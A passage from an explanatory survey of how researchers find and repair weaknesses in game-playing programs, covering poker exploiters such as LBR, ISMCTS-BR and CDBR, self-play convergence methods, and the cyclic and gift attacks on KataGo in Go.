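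| Call in the first two rounds, then 56 bet sizes | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Each program would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. Nothing in their match results suggested this. In the 2016 competition, every match among the top three programs ended with a margin of less than 24 mbb a hand. Slumbot beat Act1 in that competition, although LBR's best result against Slumbot was higher than its best against Act1.

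These losses came from stored strategies rather than an evaluator. The programs had solved a simplified version of poker in advance, which grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. Against Hyperborean 2014, LBR won 4,789 mbb even when it used only bets the program had planned for, so unfamiliar bet sizes can't explain the loss. Lisý and Bowling attribute most of it to the grouping of hands.

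In another test, LBR made the same program look safe or badly exploitable depending on which bets LBR could make. The program didn't group hands, but it had planned for only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and go all in. When LBR used the same four actions, it lost 536 mbb a hand, although a full best response with those actions would have won 90. When LBR could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403.

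### Results against programs that search

LBR has lost to all three of the evaluator-based poker programs described earlier:

| Program | Won from LBR, mbb per hand |
|---|---|
| DeepStack | 383 ± 112 |
| Student of Games | 434 ± 9 |
| ReBeL | 881 ± 94 |

The figures are not a ranking of the programs, because LBR's permitted actions differed between tests. Against ReBeL, for example, LBR had to call in the first two rounds and could then fold, call, bet the pot or go all in. DeepStack faced several versions of LBR with different permitted actions.

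Beating LBR by more also doesn't show that a program is harder to exploit. LBR lost more to ReBeL than the 750 mbb it would have lost by folding every hand, so the result partly measures how poorly LBR played. The program with four planned actions had also beaten LBR by 536 mbb, but a few unfamiliar bets were enough to exploit that program heavily.

The results suggest that DeepStack doesn't have the weakness LBR found in the older programs. DeepStack groups similar hands only in the input to its evaluator. It chooses actions based on its exact cards, whereas the older programs played every hand in a group the same way. But LBR is poorly suited to finding evaluator errors. It assumes that the betting stops after its next action, so it can't plan a series of bets that leads to a situation the evaluator misvalues.

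### Learned best responses

Timbers and colleagues replaced LBR's fixed assumption about future betting with a trained network. Their exploiter, ISMCTS-BR, is trained by reinforcement learning against a frozen agent. Because the agent never changes, the game becomes a single-player problem, and its optimal solution is exactly the best response to that agent.

Before each move, the exploiter runs many simulated games from its current information state:

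1. Calculate the target's range from its known strategy, as LBR does, and draw one possible hidden state from it.
2. Follow a path through the search tree. The exploiter's moves depend on earlier simulations and on the network's suggestions, and the target's moves come from its own policy.
3. On reaching a situation that isn't in the tree yet, add it and use the network's value. If the game ends first, use the actual result.
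4. Update the tree and start the next simulation.

After the last simulation, the exploiter chooses its move according to how often it tried each one. The network trains on the final results of its games and on the search's move choices.

This network needs only the exploiter's information state as input, whereas the evaluators in ReBeL and DeepStack need the ranges of both players. The target's strategy is fixed, so what the exploiter has seen determines the target's range, and the situation has a definite value. But that value holds for only one target, so a new target requires a new network. Each training run used about 128 of Google's TPU chips to play games and four more to train the network.

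In most tests with a known or estimated best response, ISMCTS-BR won at least 90% of the available winnings. These tests included random opponents in Leduc poker, Goofspiel and small versions of Scotland Yard. In limit hold'em against a random opponent, it won 7,960 mbb summed over both seats, compared with 5,690 for LBR and 8,800 for the exact best response. Against strategies produced by ten iterations of a CFR variant in Goofspiel and Scotland Yard, it won at least 94% of the available winnings.

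Training an exploiter also shows how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, always folding has an exploitability of 1, and a strategy from seven iterations of a CFR variant has 1.01. The two are almost equally exploitable, but the exploiter ISMCTS-BR took longer to learn to beat the second. An opponent with limited practice would probably win less against it.

In Go, Timbers and colleagues trained two versions of AlphaZero. The first learned its evaluator from the final results of games, and the second from estimates made 25 steps later, a form of bootstrapping. The second was clearly stronger in direct play, where the first won only 23% of the games. Yet the exploiter won about 40% of its games against the second version and only about 20% against the first.

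This comparison doesn't establish that bootstrapped training makes an evaluator more exploitable. A copy of either agent would win half its games against the original, so an exploiter that wins 20% or 40% hasn't found a profitable attack. The results may show only that one agent was easier to learn against.

A different training schedule gave much stronger evidence, with the exploiter eventually winning about 90% of its games. It first played AlphaZero at one simulation per move, then kept training as the target moved up to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 simulations. Starting against a weak target gave the exploiter occasional wins to learn from, which are rare against a full-strength one. Anyone who stopped after the first experiment might have concluded that the agents were safe. Exploiters later beat the Go program KataGo as well, and its developers added the resulting positions to its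 training.

### Using an evaluator to attack

Training a new network for every target takes a lot of computation. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) describes an attack that uses an existing evaluator instead. The method, continual depth-limited best response (CDBR), runs an ordinary depth-limited search, except that the opponent inside the search tree follows the target's known strategy. The evaluator scores the leaves as if both players would play an equilibrium from there on. After moving, the attacker searches again from the new situation.

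CDBR can therefore detect the target's mistakes only when they fall inside the search tree. Suppose line A contains an early mistake worth 0.2 points, and line B contains a later one worth 1 point. If the tree includes only the first mistake, the evaluator rates B at 0, and the attacker chooses A, gaining only 0.2. A shallower search that reaches neither mistake would rate the lines equally and might choose B by luck. Milec and colleagues did find that searching deeper sometimes reduced the winnings.

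Even so, the method did well against random opponents. The table shows the percentage of the best response's winnings that each attacker obtained:

| Game | CDBR, one move ahead | CDBR, three moves ahead | ISMCTS-BR | Best equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 74.4% | 96% | 98% | 32.6% |
| Goofspiel, five cards | 93.5% | 100% | 95% | 50.4% |
| Goofspiel, six cards | 90.7% | 100% | 97% | 45.9% |

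The last column gives the most that any agent could win while playing an equilibrium strategy, which shows how much an agent forgoes if it never tries to exploit its opponents.

With a perfect evaluator, CDBR also wins at least the value of the game, which is the average result when both players play an equilibrium. LBR has no such guarantee, and in Leduc poker it stopped winning against targets produced by 34 or more iterations of CFR, although they were still exploitable.

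Milec and colleagues also compared three exploiters on Slumbot, each limited to folding, calling, betting the pot and going all in. CDBR won 1,774 ± 137 mbb a hand and LBR won 1,388 ± 150. Timbers and colleagues had reported 1,259 for ISMCTS-BR, without a margin of error. These figures are far below the 4,020 that LBR won from Slumbot in 2016, but Slumbot's developer confirmed that it played a different strategy in the newer tests. Against that strategy, LBR no longer gained anything from waiting until the third round.

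The method finds almost no errors in an evaluator if the attacker and target search to the same leaves with that evaluator. The target's strategy is already close to an equilibrium of the game defined by the evaluator's leaf values, so no reply looks profitable to the attacker. The attacker needs a better evaluator, a deeper search, or the results of complete games, which ISMCTS-BR learns from.

A pure exploiter can also be very weak against anyone but its target. Milec and colleagues limit this weakness with a second method, which solves a game where the opponent follows the known strategy with probability p and otherwise plays freely, and the attacker doesn't know which. The attacker's gain is its winnings above the value of the game. Apart from terms for the evaluator's and solver's errors, its own exploitability is at most p/(1 − p) times that gain, so at p = 0.5 it is no more than the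 gain. In Leduc poker, exploitability at that setting rarely reached a tenth of the gain, but with an imperfect evaluator and a nearly optimal target it could exceed the gain.

### Repairs in Libratus and AlphaStar

The exploiters described so far measure weaknesses without repairing them. Libratus, a poker program by Brown and Sandholm, repaired some of its own weaknesses during a January 2017 match, in which it beat four professionals by 147 mbb a hand. Early in each hand, Libratus played from a stored strategy that covered a limited list of bet sizes. If a professional bet an unlisted amount, the program treated it as a similar amount on the list.

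Lisý and Bowling's program with four planned actions shows how much a program can lose through this kind of rounding. It lost 1,849 mbb a hand when LBR could only fold, call, go all in, make the smallest legal bet, or bet two, four or eight times the pot. Libratus reduced the problem by computing new parts of its strategy overnight for bet sizes that the professionals had used. If they found an amount that it handled badly, the new strategy could remove their advantage by the next day.

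This repair extended Libratus's stored strategy and didn't retrain an evaluator, because Libratus had no learned evaluator. A bet size could go on the list because the professionals used it, whether or not they had profited from it, so the repair didn't depend on finding a mistake first. The match result covers the whole program, so it doesn't show how much the overnight additions contributed.

DeepMind trained exploiters as part of building AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II. The game also has hidden information, since players see only the areas near their own units and buildings. AlphaStar's main agents learned to beat a whole league of agents, including older versions of themselves. One group of exploiters trained only against the current main agents, and another trained to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. Frozen copies of the exploiters joined the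 league, so the main agents had to learn to beat them.

DeepMind also trained smaller leagues for comparison and found that including exploiters made the main agents stronger. Training against exploiters changed AlphaStar's policy, the network that chooses its actions. AlphaStar also learned value estimates, but used them only to guide training, not to search during play. The exploiters supplied new opponents for complete games rather than a set of positions with corrected values. The improvement therefore supports training against exploiters, but doesn't test whether correcting an evaluator at the positions they find would have the same effect.

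### Worst match-ups and flawed opponents

When nobody has built an exploiter for a game, researchers sometimes judge a program by its worst result against a group of existing programs. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, did this for several search methods in seven-card Goofspiel and a version of Liar's Dice. They trained ten evaluators, played the methods against one another, and reported each method's lowest win rate against any opponent. They call this "a very limited approximation of exploitability", since none of the opponents was built to exploit another method.

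In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, testing a player against a group of opponents can miss a serious weakness. Suppose player 1 always plays Paper, and the group contains one opponent who always plays Rock and one who plays the equilibrium mix. Player 1 wins a point a game from the first and breaks even with the second, so its worst result against the group is 0. An opponent who always played Scissors would win 2 points a game from player 1, but the group doesn't include one.

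The same study shows that an opponent can profit from a flaw in the search even when no evaluator is involved. In one example, player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 then either guesses, winning a point if correct and nothing otherwise, or forfeits and loses a point. Player 1's stored strategy forfeits half the time and guesses heads half the time, so it averages 0 points if player 2 chose heads and −0.5 if player 2 chose tails. A search that only has to match these values can return the stored strategy unchanged, although guessing heads and tails equally often would average 0.5 in both cases.

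Kubíček and colleagues avoid many such solutions by having the search assign a small probability to the opponent entering each of the situations. In small games that they could solve completely, this sometimes cut exploitability by more than half. Retraining an evaluator on a position where those losses appeared would not have fixed their cause, which was in the search.

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) uses weak opponents for a different purpose, which is to train a poker agent to win more from players who make mistakes. The agent reads a record of earlier hands against the same opponent and adapts its play. It trains against its strongest past versions, a wider collection of past versions, and handmade strategies with deliberate flaws, such as betting too aggressively or too cautiously.

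In Leduc poker, AlphaExploitem won about 1.0 big blinds a hand from the flawed opponents, compared with 0.5 for a version that trained only in the league and couldn't read earlier hands. In Kuhn poker, the figures were about 0.38 and 0.03. The agent also did well against flawed strategies it hadn't trained against. Hiding the record of earlier hands roughly halved its winnings, so adapting to the opponent accounted for much of the gain.

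The handmade opponents don't search for AlphaExploitem's weaknesses or change when it improves. They might still expose an error by chance, because bad play leads to situations that two strong players would avoid. But an opponent that bets too often keeps doing so whether or not it works, while an exploiter would keep only the bets that AlphaExploitem answers badly.

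## Does the cycle of attack and repair converge?

Repairing an evaluator changes the program's strategy, and the new strategy may have weaknesses the old one didn't have. If trainers keep attacking and repairing the evaluator, exploitability may fall towards zero, or old weaknesses may keep returning. The outcome depends on what each repair trains the program to do and how much the program retains from earlier repairs.

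### Training only against the latest exploiter

Suppose a program always plays Rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors+, and an exploiter learns to play Paper. If the trainers retrain the program only to beat each new exploiter, it switches to Scissors, and the next exploiter plays Rock. The program then switches to Paper, and the next exploiter plays Scissors. The third repair returns the program to Rock, and the cycle repeats without end.

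After each repair, the program beats the exploiter that the repair was meant to counter by one or two points a game, so a test against that exploiter would always look like a success. But the program's exploitability rises from 1 to 2, stays at 2 after another repair, and then returns to 1.

Self-play can cycle in the same way. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that some methods that learn move values can't randomize between moves. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust move probabilities directly, can, but without some restraint they generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically.

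### Averaging over past opponents

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, trains each new strategy against the average of all earlier ones. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium. The table shows a run of Rock-Paper-Scissors+ in which both players start with Rock and settle ties in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors.

| Rounds | Average strategy (r, p, s) | Exploitability of the average |
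|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 10 | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.20 |
| 100 | (0.41, 0.43, 0.16) | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | (0.414, 0.381, 0.205) | 0.029 |

In every round, the newest reply is still a single move with an exploitability of 1 or 2, so only the average is worth playing. The average also improves slowly, with its exploitability falling by a factor of about seven between 10 rounds and 1,000.

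In games with several moves, averaging two strategies means picking one at random before the game and playing it to the end. Suppose one strategy bets with probability 0.9 and then bets again with probability 0.8, while the other uses 0.1 and 0.2. A player who has already bet is nine times as likely to be following the first strategy as the second. The average strategy therefore bets again with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, not the 0.5 given by averaging 0.8 and 0.2.

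Brown and colleagues developed a faster variant for ReBeL that gives more weight to later rounds in the average and to the opponent's latest strategy when computing a reply. In poker and Liar's Dice, its error after T rounds eventually fell almost in proportion to 1/T, but they report that modern versions of CFR still converge much faster in most large games.

### Keeping every exploiter

Double oracle keeps a list of strategies and treats choosing from the list as a small game, called the metagame. In each round, it solves the metagame for an equilibrium mixture, finds a best response to that mixture in the full game, and adds the response to the list. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, if the list starts with only Rock, the best response is Paper. Paper beats Rock, so the next mixture is pure Paper, and the best response to that is Scissors. With all three moves on the list, the equilibrium plays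 Rock and Paper with probability 0.4 each and Scissors with probability 0.2, and no response beats it. Exploitability rose from 1 to 2 before it fell to 0, so a rise after one repair doesn't show that the method is failing.

In a finite game, the method must end, because every round either adds a new strategy or finds no reply that wins anything. But a player with three actions at each of 20 information states has about 3.5 billion deterministic strategies. Rudolph and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Zhang and Sandholm prove exponential lower bounds for double oracle, so it can need an enormous number of rounds in bad cases.

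Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a learned version of double oracle. It trains each best response by reinforcement learning and estimates the metagame's payoffs from matches. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) adapts fictitious play in a similar way, using one network to learn replies and another to learn the average strategy. AlphaStar's league also kept frozen opponents but chose among them by different rules.

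Learned versions of double oracle, such as PSRO, lose part of the guarantee. Exact double oracle stops when no winning reply exists, but PSRO may stop because its exploiter failed to find one. Each round of PSRO also requires a full reinforcement-learning run. For a program that searches, each entry on the list would be a saved evaluator together with its search. A list of 50 would need matches for 1,225 pairings.

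### Convergence proofs for evaluators

Training on values found by search can correct an evaluator without tailoring it to one opponent. The value of a public belief state depends on best play by both sides from that point on, so a search that solves the state should find the same value whichever exploiter led there. The results of games against an exploiter depend on that exploiter, and training on them could start the cycle again. With labels from search, each correction brings the evaluator closer to a fixed target, provided that the values at the search's leaves are right and the evaluator retains the correction.

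ReBeL's Theorem 2 assumes perfect retention, since its idealised evaluator is a table that keeps the latest value of every solved belief state. Its error bound of C/√T, where T is the number of CFR iterations per search, also requires unlimited self-play. The bound takes a slightly different form in the appendix, where the stored values are those of some pair of strategies within C/√T of equilibrium. This form suits positions that have several correct lists of values.

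The proof works backwards from the end of the game and, within each search, forwards through the iterations. The forward part is easiest to see in Rock-Paper-Scissors+, with four iterations per search and exact values for each solved range. For an unsolved range, the evaluator returns zeros, which add no regret, so the strategy stays the same on the next iteration.

| Ranges in the table | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
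|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | equal thirds | equal thirds | equal thirds | equal thirds |
| Equal thirds | equal thirds | (0.20, 0.80, 0) | (0.20, 0.80, 0) | (0.20, 0.80, 0) |
| The above and (0.20, 0.80, 0) | equal thirds | (0.20, 0.80, 0) | (0.87, 0.13, 0) | (0.87, 0.13, 0) |
| The above and (0.87, 0.13, 0) | equal thirds | (0.20, 0.80, 0) | (0.87, 0.13, 0) | (0.47, 0.19, 0.33) |

Once the table holds the right value for one iteration, the next iteration's range is the same in every later search, because CFR is deterministic. ReBeL picks a random iteration each time, so it eventually solves that range too. After enough games, the table contains every range that the search uses.

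Schmid and colleagues' informal argument for Student of Games relies on the same kind of perfect memory. It shows convergence as T grows without limit, but gives no rate.

The memory requirement grows quickly. Suppose a game takes four successive searches of 1,000 iterations each, and every search except the last has one leaf. The first search can produce 1,000 different ranges at its leaf. Each range needs its own search, which can produce 1,000 more, and so on. The table may have to store about a billion belief states, even though there are only three public situations at the leaves.

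### What changes when the evaluator is a network

A network shares its parameters across all inputs, so correcting its values for one belief state changes its values for others. Suppose the network has learned the correct values at equal thirds, which are 0 for Rock, +1 for Paper and −2 for Scissors. Training on another range then changes them to 0.1, 0.9 and −2. The range on the second iteration becomes (0.26, 0.74, 0) instead of (0.20, 0.80, 0). The proof no longer applies, because the search has moved to a range that the program may never have solved.

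This doesn't have to cause a mistake. Scissors is the best reply to both ranges, so a network that has learned the right values at (0.20, 0.80, 0) may also give the right ones at (0.26, 0.74, 0), where the table would return zeros. Sharing parameters makes learning possible with far less data than the proof requires, but corrections are no longer permanent.

Forgetting can produce a cycle even when every label is correct. Suppose the evaluator correctly rates the equilibrium at 0 but rates two other options, X and Y, at +0.1 when both are worth −0.2. The program chooses X, an exploiter punishes it, and the trainers correct the rating of X. The program then chooses Y, and the trainers correct that rating too. If the examples of X have meanwhile left the training data, the rating of X can drift back up, and the program returns to X.

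ReBeL's store holds 12 million examples, and new ones replace the oldest. ReBeL's random moves still reach some positions that the program now avoids, but they rarely repeat long attacks. If every search started from the same situation, with the earlier setting of eight possible moves and a 25% chance of exploring, the store would contain about 5,900 examples from a leaf behind two avoided moves by the same player, but only about six from a leaf behind four. It would usually contain none from a leaf behind five. Trainers who repaired an attack that long would have to keep its examples permanently.

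Keeping old examples creates a different problem, because bootstrapped labels go out of date. Suppose the label for position A relied on the evaluator's rating of B. Correcting B gives A a new label of −1, but three old labels of 0 may still be in the store. A network trained to minimise squared error on these four examples would learn a value of −0.25 for A, whereas the idealised table would overwrite the old value. Brown and colleagues remove half of ReBeL's stored data after 20 training epochs, because an untrained network produced the earliest labels. Trainers could avoid the conflict by keeping old positions and solving them again with the current evaluator, but this would require more searches.

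Training may still succeed in practice. Schmid and colleagues measured falling exploitability in their small games, and they say that success in practice depends on what the network can represent and how well it trains. Brown and colleagues averaged their Liar's Dice results over the last three saved networks to reduce variance, which suggests that exploitability still varied from one network to the next.

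### A comparison of 7,000 training runs

Rudolph and colleagues tested whether methods built on the guarantees above do better than simpler ones. They wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in five games with millions of information states each. One is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, played on a three-by-three board where players can't see each other's moves. In Hex, players try to connect opposite edges of the board. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn instead of choosing again.

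The comparison set three generic policy-gradient methods, PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent (MMD), against NFSP, PSRO and the CFR-based learned method ESCHER. A seventh method, R-NaD, also uses policy gradients but in a less standard form. Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings per method in each game with three random seeds, then reran the best five with ten new seeds. This took 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs, each of 10 million steps.

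The methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and CFR did not outperform the generic policy-gradient methods on exploitability. ESCHER did poorly in every game. PSRO found an equilibrium in ordinary Dark Hex with some settings and seeds but not others. NFSP and R-NaD came close to the generic methods in some games but usually did worse. The results of direct matches were similar. The table shows PPO's average result per game, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

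| Game | Information states, in millions | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

A result of 0.49 in Liar's Dice, which has no draws, means winning about 75% of games.

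The generic methods probably avoid the usual cycling because they regularise the strategy and limit its changes. In MMD, each update maximises

expected value − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ),

where π is the new strategy, πₜ the current one and ρ a fixed reference, such as choosing all moves equally often. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number α sets the strength of the pull towards the reference, and a smaller η means smaller steps.

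The pull towards the reference also moves the point where learning settles. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, with equal thirds as the reference, the settled strategies are:

| α | Strategy (r, p, s) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.43, 0.31, 0.27) | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | (0.413, 0.386, 0.201) | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | (0.401, 0.399, 0.200) | 0.0014 |

A method can therefore start with a strong pull for stability and weaken it as training continues. No exploiter is involved.

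Rudolph and colleagues say their results support this approach but don't settle the question. Four of the five games are similar, and the researchers tested only one version of each game-theoretic method, although dozens exist. Preliminary runs suggested that all the methods would continue to improve after 10 million steps. The short training runs may have hurt PSRO especially, since it has to train a new response in every round.

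The study also provides little evidence about evaluators used in search, because all seven methods it compares learn strategies without searching during play. It leaves out ReBeL and Student of Games. It does show that a convergence guarantee for an exact method is weak evidence about its learned version.

### Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent

Two recent programs applied regularised self-play to much larger games. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) describes Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. More than 10^33 arrangements are possible. Ataraxos trained by playing itself, starting with strong regularisation and large updates and later reducing both. It also searches during play, using a separate network to guess the hidden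 pieces.

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The series lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. In Barrage, a Stratego variant with eight pieces per side, he first played 50 games against the network without search and lost 26 to 21, with three draws. He then lost 31 to 14, with five draws, to the version with search, even though both versions arranged their pieces the same way.

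These matches were attacks by a skilled human, but 20 or 50 games give far less practice than a trained exploiter gets. The main text and methods section describe no exploiter trained against Ataraxos and give no figure for its exploitability. During development, Sokota and colleagues did find that when they weakened the regularisation too quickly, the program's play became less varied and was often easy to exploit.

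Another of their experiments shows a search exploiting errors in its own network. Ataraxos had an Elo rating of 2,095 without search and 2,218 with its normal search. When Sokota and colleagues removed the term that keeps the search close to the network's own strategy, the rating fell to 1,733. They attribute the drop to the search overfitting to quirks of the network that other opponents don't share. Limiting how far a search can depart from a trained strategy may therefore reduce the harm from evaluator errors without correcting them.

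In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game in which players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture the opponent's general. The agent trained only against its current self, never against older versions or exploiters, and learned only from wins and losses. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month test and won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

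Straka and colleagues deployed a network whose parameters were a moving average over roughly the last 1,000 training iterations. They think this helps the agent retain answers to opponents it no longer meets in self-play. From iteration 4,000 onwards, the averaged network was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one. But this figure comes from matches between the two networks, which don't test whether averaging prevents forgetting. Averaging parameters also isn't the same as averaging strategies, so the guarantee for fictitious play doesn't apply.

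Like the Ataraxos paper, the paper reports no trained exploiter and no measured exploitability in its main text. The two results show that self-play can produce a program that beats the best human players without a separate cycle of attack and repair, but not how much a purpose-built opponent could win against it.

### What match wins leave unknown

Suppose an attack always beats a program, but an ordinary opponent happens to use it in only one game in 10,000. A test of 1,147 games, like the Generals.io one, would have about an 89% chance of missing it. An exploiter that trained for ten million games could come across the attack about 1,000 times and learn to repeat it.

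Match results also depend on how strong the opponents are and what they know about the program. DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind, won 42 of 50 online games in 2022. According to Sokota and colleagues, those opponents were far below the top level and didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

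Trainers could test the repair cycle directly on the five games in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison. Liar's Dice suits this best because each player has only 15 distinguishable rolls and an evaluator could easily take both players' ranges as input. They could attack a program, correct its evaluator, and calculate exact exploitability after every round. Checking whether old attacks start working again would help them distinguish forgotten corrections from newly discovered weaknesses.

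## What happened when Go programs trained on the positions that beat them?

Go hides nothing from either player, so a position has a definite value without any ranges. Researchers have used Go to test the repair cycle directly. They trained a program on positions that had fooled it, then trained new exploiters against the repaired program. None of the hidden-information programs described so far went through both steps, so it isn't known whether the results carry over to poker or Scotland Yard.

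The program is KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of the tests. Like AlphaZero, it learns by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and also acts as the evaluator, estimating the chance of winning. The evaluator learns from the final results of those games.

Researchers measure the size of KataGo's search in visits. On each visit, the search follows one path through the tree of possible moves to a new position, gets the network's estimate for it, and updates the average values along the path. With one visit, KataGo plays its network's top suggestion without looking ahead. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a KataGo network from December 2023 needs only 64 visits per move to exceed the highest rating any human has reached.

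### The cyclic attack

A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, describes the attack. The exploiter builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The exploiter then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, but its evaluator keeps predicting a win, even many moves after the ring is lost.

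Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), found this attack by training an exploiter against a frozen copy of KataGo, much as Timbers and colleagues trained their best responses. The exploiter learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's parameters. Training began against a weak KataGo with very little search, and KataGo's search visits increased as the exploiter improved.

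The finished exploiter won 97% of games against a KataGo network from June 2022 that used 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used 10 million visits, the exploiter still won 72%. Searching more than 2,000 times as much prevented only about a quarter of KataGo's losses. The exploiter otherwise plays poorly, and amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

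### Starting self-play from the losing positions

In December 2022, KataGo's lead developer, David Wu, began using hand-written positions based on the attack as starting points for 0.08% of the program's self-play games. Online players found other kinds of rings that fooled the program, and adding those positions raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

KataGo plays both sides from each of these positions, and its network learns from the games as it does from any others. Both players can see the whole board, so starting from them doesn't distort the players' beliefs, as it can in hidden-information games. The results can still be misleading at first, because the network may overlook the capture for both sides. The original exploiter's win rate dropped sharply only several hundred million training steps after KataGo began training on the first such positions.

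Wu had already used the same technique on other weaknesses. KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games from positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches, including some from a difficult opening sequence called the Flying Dagger. Early versions misplayed this opening, and the added positions eventually corrected the problem. A Go network that Tseng and colleagues trained without these positions lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after misplaying the same opening.

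The repair also worked against the original cyclic exploiter. KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, and a later network never lost to it. But Tseng and colleagues report that further training raised the exploiter's win rate from 0% to as much as 92%. The table shows the results for the original and later exploiters, all of which used 600 visits per move.

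| KataGo network | Exploiter | KataGo's visits | Exploiter's win rate | Exploiter's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | cyclic, retrained on this network | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | cyclic, retrained on 2023 networks | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
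| December 2023 | cyclic, retrained on 2023 networks | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | cyclic, retrained on this network | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | cyclic, retrained on this network | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The gift exploiter started from an early version of the original exploiter, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack. It found a different weakness involving the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. KataGo gives away two stones when it needs to capture one in return, but superko forbids the recapture. One of the exploiter's groups that had seemed lost then survives, which can decide the game.

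In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift exploiter and the latest cyclic exploiter to KataGo's training. By May, the gift exploiter's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the cyclic exploiter's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older cyclic exploiter against the May 2024 network. The retrained exploiter learned to build a larger, longer ring and won most of its games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

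This retraining took 293 GPU-days (days of computation on one graphics card of a particular type), compared with an estimated 41,511 to train the KataGo network. The 9% in the table is higher because it includes training the older exploiter. An attacker who already has one exploiter may therefore need only 0.7% of the program's training compute to produce the next.

The evaluator's error behind the gift attack was probably there before anyone trained KataGo on cyclic positions, so the attack doesn't appear to be a side effect of that repair. After Tseng and colleagues reported the attack, Wu checked older networks and found that they also misjudged the positions it produced.

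### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers added few attack positions because they wanted the program to remain strong in ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues tested a heavier dose. They started with the June 2022 network and the original exploiter, then alternated between two steps:

1. Train the defender, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter and 82% against itself.
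2. Freeze the defender and train the exploiter until it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or reaches a limit on compute.

The training ran for nine rounds. The defender learned only from its own moves, so a self-play game produced twice as much data as a game against the exploiter. Self-play therefore supplied about 90% of the data. In earlier trials, a self-play share of 80% or less had often made the network much weaker, and a share of 95% or more had slowed the repair of its vulnerability.

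In every round, the defender, playing at 256 visits, soon won more than 95% of its games against the exploiter it was training on, though it rarely reached 100%. It also kept beating the exploiters from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included all earlier games. Forgetting, which could return a repair cycle to its starting point, therefore doesn't explain the failures that followed.

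Three exploiters then attacked the final defender. One was the ninth in the series. Tseng and colleagues trained the other two separately, one starting from the early version that could not carry out a cyclic attack and the other from the original cyclic exploiter.

| Exploiter | Share of the defender's compute | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | 26% | not given | 59% | 42% |
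| New, from the early version | just under 5% | 81% | 4% | not given |
| New, from the original exploiter | 9% | 91% | 5% | not given |

All three exploiters used cyclic attacks. The ninth built an unusually small group inside the ring. The one from the early version left many of its own stones open to immediate capture. KataGo could have saved its ring by capturing some of them, but it filled one of the ring's last liberties instead.

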